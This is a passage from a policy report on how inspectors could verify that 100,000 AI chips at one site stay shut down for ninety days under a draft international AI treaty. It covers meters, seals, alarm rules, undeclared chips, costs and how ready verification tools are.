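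A server could still get power from a cable that bypasses the panels, so the verifier also needs the energy balance. If the house load runs through a small temporary supply with a suitable meter, and the chillers and pumps have their own meters, the balance might be accurate to within 30 kilowatts. By the same reasoning as before, a hidden load of up to 60 kilowatts could go unnoticed, using up to 130 megawatt-hours over the ninety days.

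Diesel could add to this if a generator supplied the servers through an unmetered cable. If the temperature-corrected tank readings could miss 19,000 litres, or 0.5% of the store, the generators could have produced 70 megawatt-hours unnoticed. Together, the two sources could supply 200 megawatt-hours, enough for 2.2 to 6.8 × 10²³ operations. The operator could no longer complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, but could still exceed the limit for further training of an existing model.

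Seals and visits have to cover that remainder. Using 200 megawatt-hours over ninety days means an average draw of 93 kilowatts, enough to run 11 servers at full load. Those servers would occupy at least three racks, which someone would have to open to connect the new cable. With 100 random seal checks a day, inspectors would have a 72% chance of finding an opened rack within 13 days, the time the servers would need to reach 10²³ operations in the fast case. By day 30 the chance would be 94%. An unannounced walk with the thermal camera should find all three racks if they are running at the time.

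Finer meters help less in the other two versions. An idle panel of 20 servers draws about 37 kilowatts. Vercellino and colleagues found that the average draw of idle H100s varied by about 0.1 watts, so an alarm limit 3% above the normal reading seems achievable. That limit would catch one server at full load but not one chip, which adds about 0.6 kilowatts. One working chip on each panel would total 625 across the site, enough for 1.9 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. These scattered chips can train together only over the network, which is another reason to switch the network off.

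At the half-working site, the panel meters can show that the idle half is off, but the verifier still needs another way to check the working half. Even the lowest β that Kimpson and colleagues calculate, 0.030, would allow about 12 × 10²⁴ operations on 50,000 chips. That value also assumes that the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed.

The rhythm detector would not close this gap either. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one large workload took 90% of the AI computing power, and four small training runs, each taking 1.25%, always ran as part of the normal background. In a 50,000-chip facility, 1.25% is about 625 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 19 days.

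| Version | Possible hidden operations, one site meter | Possible hidden operations, finer meters and fuel records |
|---|---|---|
| All powered off | 4.3–13 × 10²⁴ | 0.2–0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| All powered idle | 18–46 × 10²⁴ | 1.9–4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Half working | 160–450 × 10²⁴ | About 12 × 10²⁴ at best |

Only the first version gets below the treaty's limit for new training runs, so the parties should power the chips off if they can choose. The next table shows what each piece of evidence contributes in that version.

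| Evidence | What it excludes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, signatures and restart test | Dummies in place of declared chips at the start and end | Chips removed and returned in between |
| Gate checks and cameras | Servers leaving the site | Exits that the inspectors do not know about |
| Panel meters | Any server running on its normal cable | Cables that bypass the panels |
| Boundary and house-load meters | A steady hidden load above 60 kW | About 50 chips |
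| Fuel stock, hour counters and generator meters | More than 70 MWh of undeclared diesel power | About 30 chips, on average |
| Rack and breaker seals | Most racks opened for more than a month | Recent openings, and seals that someone has copied |
| Thermal walk-through | Racks running during the visit | Racks running at other times |
| Thermal images from outside | Most of the site running | Up to a few thousand chips |
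| Staff interviews | Cheating that many employees know about | Cheating by a small, loyal team |

### When two pieces of evidence are independent

The evidence may be weaker than the table suggests, because several items could fail together. Two items are independent only if no single act or fault could spoil both.

Suppose the seals have a 20% chance of missing a violation and the meters have a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. But if one corrupt inspector looks after both, the seals may fail whenever the meters do, and the chance that both miss it could be as high as 10%, the same as with the meters alone.

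A utility bill and the operator's own display count as one source if both take their signal from the same current transformer. Two meters from different makers are better, unless the inspectors calibrated both against the same faulty instrument. Baker and colleagues want cameras to protect the other verification equipment as well as the chips, so if a camera fails, the verifier should also have less confidence in any meter it was protecting.

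Power and heat measurements are a good pair because they involve different equipment, so an operator who tampers with a meter does not make the servers any cooler. Fuel records and hour counters are a weaker pair because the same staff look after both, though they would have to falsify each separately.

If someone had moved the chips to another site, the power, heat and fuel readings would all be low and accurate. More meters at the original site would not reveal the move, so the verifier also needs the gate checks, the rack seals and the chip count.

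People can provide evidence that does not depend on instruments. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. At this site, a technician could report warm racks in a closed hall without knowing anything about the meters. Interviews are less useful in a state where employees fear punishment, so the draft treaty would require its members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

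### Alarm rules

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. These times determine how often inspectors need to check.

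For the idle site, a sensible significant quantity would be the 294 megawatt-hours that a run of 10²⁴ operations takes in the fast case. All 100,000 chips could finish that run in under three hours, while 129 would need the full ninety days, so the time available to detect it depends on how many are running. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. A single alarm limit cannot work for both cases, because brief, harmless changes would keep setting off a limit low enough to detect 129 chips.

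The verifier can solve this by requiring small loads to last longer before they count:

| Trigger | How long it must last | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A panel declared off reads more than 1 kW | 5 minutes | Inspectors go to the racks at once |
| Unexplained load above 500 kW | 15 minutes | Inspectors enter within an hour |
| Unexplained load above 100 kW | One-day average | Operator explains within 24 hours |
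| Unexplained load above 30 kW | One-week average | Operator explains within 48 hours, and inspectors visit if the explanation fails |
| Broken seal, dark camera or lost meter signal | Any | Inspectors examine it the same day |

These limits are proposals for this site, not established standards. The second rule covers the fastest violation, in which the whole site somehow starts at once. The chips could then perform at most 4.5 × 10²³ operations during the 15-minute wait and the hour of travel.

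Some evidence suggests that such rules do not need exact tuning. Kimpson tested variations of the H200 monitor's three-out-of-five alarm rule, ranging from two out of three to five out of five. Every version detected all the hidden bursts and raised no more than four false alarms in about eight hours of idling.

Short waiting times can also produce many false alarms over ninety days. The rhythm detector had a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, or about 260 false alarms over the shutdown. When it analyzed a whole day at a time, the rate was 0.1%, so the chance of any false alarm in ninety days would be about 9%.

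### What to check before suspecting the operator

An alarm means that the verifier needs an explanation, not that it has found a violation. Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way. When inspectors find a discrepancy, they measure again, examine the records and ask the state to explain. The IAEA's Board of Governors then decides whether the state has broken its agreement. Similarly, the draft treaty's technical body collects the evidence, and its Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides whether there was a violation.

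The inspectors should start with the explanations they can check without the operator's help. They can compare the suspect meter with a second one, test it with a known load, and then look at the weather and the calendar of generator tests. They need to ask about contractors, repairs or a failed pump only after these checks.

At a powered-idle site, a likely cause of a rise in power draw is an open but inactive program of the kind Lei and colleagues studied. If a maintenance tool opens a program on every chip, each server's draw should rise by about 0.4 kilowatts. If a few servers were doing real work, their draw would instead rise by several kilowatts each while the draw of the others stayed the same. The panel meters can show the difference within minutes.

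If the innocent explanations fail, inspectors should visit the site. The draft treaty's general procedure would often be too slow. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the state must grant access within another 24 hours. Even if the Council decided instantly, the process could take six days, long enough for about 1,900 H100s to perform 10²⁴ operations. The Council must also agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

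The agreement should therefore give the resident inspectors a standing right to enter the halls of an idle site, and reserve challenge inspections for undeclared sites. The draft already requires states to accept continuous verification at declared sites, so it would mostly need to specify response times.

If an unexplained load continues after a visit, the inspectors can ask for the complete shutdown that Koopmanschap and Barten reserve as a last resort. The operator would open the main breakers and run the house load from the small temporary supply alone. If the unexplained load persists, its power is coming from somewhere other than the main supply, and the inspectors can search for that source.

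### What a refusal of access implies

An operator may have a good reason to keep inspectors out for an hour, such as a fire or a coolant leak. The agreement should allow for this, but require the operator to give the reason at once and let the inspectors watch the exits in the meantime.

A longer refusal is more serious. The IAEA's glossary lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the methods a state might use to conceal a diversion. But a refusal does not prove that anything is hidden. The IAEA's reporting on North Korea shows how to describe such a case accurately. In its 2022 report, which Hiroshima for Peace quotes, the agency wrote that without access it "cannot confirm" what was happening there. According to NEI Magazine, the IAEA reached conclusions that year for 185 of the 186 states with safeguards agreements in force, all except North Korea.

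The verifier of an idle site should likewise report that it can no longer confirm the shutdown, rather than that the operator has started computing. Refusing access could still be a violation, because under the draft treaty the state has promised that others can continually verify that the chips are off. Keeping inspectors out breaks that promise even if the chips stay off.

How urgently the other states need to respond depends on which evidence is still coming in. If the panel meters keep sending signed readings of zero and the cameras still show intact seals, little computation could be hidden, and the states have time to negotiate. If the readings also stop, the verifier has to assume that every chip could have been running since the evidence was last sound. At the speed assumed in the treaty's calculation, 100,000 H100s could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a day. A real restart would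 be slower, but the other states would still have only hours or days to decide what to do.

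## What a proven shutdown costs and what it leaves unproved

If the ninety-day shutdown goes to plan, the verifier can show that 100,000 chips at one site did almost no computing for three months. It will learn nothing about chips the state never declared, chips that left the site before the count, computing the operator rented from a data centre abroad, or research that needs very few chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

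Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping supervised chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under supervision, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. A verified shutdown accomplishes only the first, and only at the sites it covers. They expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first task to fail as violations require less computing.

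Koopmanschap and Barten start from data by Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those probably do routine work for ordinary firms, but a million is ten times the number of chips in the worked example.

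Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large, visible sites.

Smaller sites are harder to find because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. The last column of this table uses the speed per chip from the MIRI draft treaty's calculation.

| H100s at the hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
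|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Nearly 4 months |

A site with 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if its owner doesn't try to hide it. That many chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Electricity records can also help at this size, but the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which also draw a large, steady load.

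The evidence for the threshold of 10,000 chips is weak. It comes from a test of a single image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest one it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also studied deliberate concealment only briefly. They think nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

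IFP, an American think tank, argues in an August 2026 report that technical checks can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to look for foreign chips much as they track nuclear material, using informants, intercepted communications, infrared images and supply-chain records.

### Moved chips, rented chips and research without chips

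An operator can move chips out before inspectors arrive to count them, but the makers' sales records will still include those chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that so few companies make AI chips that governments could demand their records and compare them with the declared total. This should work well for new chips, but older ones may have had several owners, and a maker's records may show only the first buyer.

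In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues project that the world's stock of chips will double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. A 1% error in the count would then grow from 200,000 chips today to 2 million.

Some of the new chips may be in warehouses for innocent reasons. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Bloomberg columnist's warning that construction delays could leave AI companies with more chips than they have room to run. Inspectors would have to count these stored chips too.

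The operator could also switch off its own chips and rent someone else's. Training on a foreign cloud service adds nothing to the power, fuel or heat readings at the idle site. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make computing providers check who their customers are. According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, an agreement between the United States and China would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. An operator might also split a training run among several firms or countries, so that no single provider's records showed its full size.

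While the main site is shut down, a small team with hardly any chips could keep looking for ways to train the same model with less computing. If it found a method that needed a tenth as much, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would be as useful as one with 10,000 is today, and the idle chips would be more useful once restarted. Koopmanschap and Barten add that scattered chips are getting better at training together over slow connections, perhaps including consumer graphics cards, which their study leaves out. Power data cannot detect any of this progress. The MIRI draft treaty would ban some kinds of research, and inspectors would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out whether it continued.

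### Restarting, storing or destroying the chips

As at Yongbyon, other states can tell from the seals that a rival is restarting, but the rival still has everything it had before the shutdown. It could have the first racks running the same day, though getting 100,000 chips to work together again might take days.

The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement under which states would only have to declare large training runs in advance, and describes it as a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI systems can do. Such an agreement makes most sense if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent, because a state that could make its lead permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. A shutdown is stronger while it lasts, because the chips do no work at all, but its value after a violation also depends on whether a temporary lead could become permanent.

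It also depends on how the other states can respond. Suppose two states have each switched off 100,000 H100s and one restarts. If the other notices within an hour, takes two days to decide and then restarts just as quickly, it will be about two days behind. At the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty, the first state could have performed 17 × 10²⁴ operations by then, or 17 times the limit for a new training run. That would be a serious violation, though perhaps not a decisive lead. A state with no idle chips of its own could respond only with diplomacy, sanctions or force.

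Moving the chips to sealed storage would lengthen the warning time to about a month, based on the earlier estimate of how long it would take to reinstall them. Storing them in a neutral country might add more time, but few governments would send their most valuable computers abroad.

Destroying the chips is the only step that the operator cannot reverse. At the mid-2025 price of about $30,000 each, destroying 100,000 H100s would cost their owner $3 billion, not counting the servers around them. A state would want to be very sure that its rival would comply before agreeing to that.

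Destroying chips would also achieve little if factories kept making them. At the growth rate that Satariano and colleagues report, the world's stock rises by 100,000 chips about every two days. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the researcher Krueger told Canada's parliament that the most robust way to stop AI development would be to stop building the chips and the factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a production halt feasible. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. But a production halt would not affect the 20 million chips that already exist, so it would complement a shutdown rather than replace it.

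### What a shutdown costs

The operator's most direct loss is the use of its chips. If each H100 would otherwise earn an assumed $2 an hour, shutting down 100,000 of them for ninety days would lose the operator $432 million. The servers would save about 229,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth $16 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, which would offset less than 4% of the loss.

A worldwide shutdown would hit an industry that already has trouble justifying its spending. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. On those figures, revenue would cover about half the spending even without a shutdown. A long shutdown would cut that revenue while companies still owed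 payments on their loans and leases.

Weak demand could also make a pause cheaper, because an operator loses little by switching off chips it cannot rent out. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower construction would be good for developers, who could concentrate on useful applications. But they are writing about building fewer data centres, and switching off the ones that people already use would be much more disruptive.

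The loss to users is harder to estimate. When one site closes, its customers may find another provider, though probably at a higher price. If every large site closed, businesses that depend on AI to write software or answer customers would have no comparable provider to switch to, and small models on local machines could replace only some of what they had lost.

A shutdown would also stop work that most supporters of a pause want to continue. IFP proposes that, if AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should move chips from the riskiest projects to serving users and making AI safer. AI Frontiers calls for developers to use large amounts of computing power to make models harder to misuse. Switched-off chips can't do any of this work, so a shutdown meant to give safety researchers more time would also take away much of their computing power.

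A shutdown's harm to other computing depends on how the site is arranged. A hospital's servers can stay on if they have their own supply cable, but separate cables do not help when several kinds of work share the same chips. The War on the Rocks article points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government might accept losing the first two and still refuse to switch the cluster off.

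### Switching chips off or supervising their use

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals. The companies want a neutral system that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

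A shutdown could provide that verification with existing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as the measure that still works when monitoring leaves doubts. IFP agrees that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. But it warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing", and recommends a public–private consortium to develop them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect governments to be more willing to sign an agreement that lets permitted work continue.

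Governments seem far from either kind of agreement. A Brookings commentary objects even to a former US official's suggestion that US-Chinese talks should aim for "modest constraints" on American AI. It argues that this would wrongly treat a dialogue about reducing risks as an arms-control negotiation. A proposal to switch off data centres would face much stronger resistance. AI Frontiers replies that political will could appear rapidly if AI caused mass unemployment or spread dangerous weapons. Governments would then have to use whatever methods were ready.

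AI Frontiers argues that the best method available now is "whole-lab inspection", rather than a shutdown or new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees and visit the data centres. Inspectors could start quickly because most companies already keep detailed logs, and services could continue during the inspections.

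The proposal's weakness is that it relies on systems the operator runs. Inspectors could question staff about a suspicious job, but they might never learn of a cluster the company left out of its logs. They would also see nearly every secret the company has. AI Frontiers responds that rival states can already steal most of these secrets through hackers and insiders. That may be true of many companies, but a government that shared this view would probably try to improve security before inviting the rival in.

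### How ready the tools are

Most of the new tools aim to confirm what working chips do without revealing the details. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one design. Devices called network taps sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. The operator sends it to a secure facility for checking, and a false copy would not match the hash.

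*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines such taps with recomputation, which means re-running declared work. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sets of results must agree. The paper is a working draft meant to bring out disagreements among specialists.

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. It says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to verify first, because some tools can check only one kind of rule.

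The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher test, described in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in all, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will attack the system, including by falsifying power readings, without showing Lucid its plan in advance. They will publish the results even if the system fails.

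Lucid allows 18 months for this work and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". It calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved, and the system cannot check undeclared chips. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power to within 10%. On a site with 100,000 working H100s, a 10% error would equal the output of 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Lucid would combine the estimate with other evidence, which would have to cover that gap.

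Lucid Computing also reports that, in Amodo's assessment, the mathematical methods have made significant progress, but the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical audits are behind schedule. According to Amodo, nobody had begun to test recomputation against determined attackers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, similarly concludes that many approaches are not ready for use at scale, though it considers stronger assurance increasingly feasible.

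The field is small enough for money to make a difference. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by optimistic measures. It estimates that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $432 million that one idle site could lose in ninety days. It also proposes a competition in which teams agree on mock rules for their clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that others cheated.

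An agreement signed next month could not rely on these tools, but electricians could begin opening breakers the same week. For an agreement several years away, planning only for a shutdown would be hard to justify. States could also combine the two approaches by switching off some chips at first and restarting them as the tools prove reliable.

### What power and heat data reveal to a rival

The War on the Rocks article raises an objection from the history of arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

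The article argues that AI verification faces a worse form of the same conflict. To be more certain about a training run, a monitor needs more information about the chips, their network and the work itself. That information could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computers and which sites support its armed forces. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets a rival learn more from the same data, including old data the rival has stored.

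This objection applies mainly to working sites, since ninety days of zero readings from a panel meter contain no secrets that a future AI system could extract. The AViD account notes that even at working sites, coarse power sensors can be an advantage if the parties worry about leaks.

Readings from before and after the shutdown reveal more sensitive information than readings taken during it. The full-load test shows how much computing power the site has, and the restart shows how quickly the state can bring it back online. Thermal images identify the coolers and transformers that an attacker would need to disable. Fuel records show how long the site can run if the grid fails.

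The article proposes that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. This is fairly easy at an idle site, where each panel meter could report only whether its reading was above or below 1 kilowatt. Both states could hold the full-load records under joint seal, open them only to investigate an alarm, and destroy them when the agreement ends.

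The declaration itself would still reveal the location and size of a state's main AI sites. Rivals can already see most of the large ones in satellite images, so they would learn more about small and military sites, where undeclared chips would also be hardest to find.
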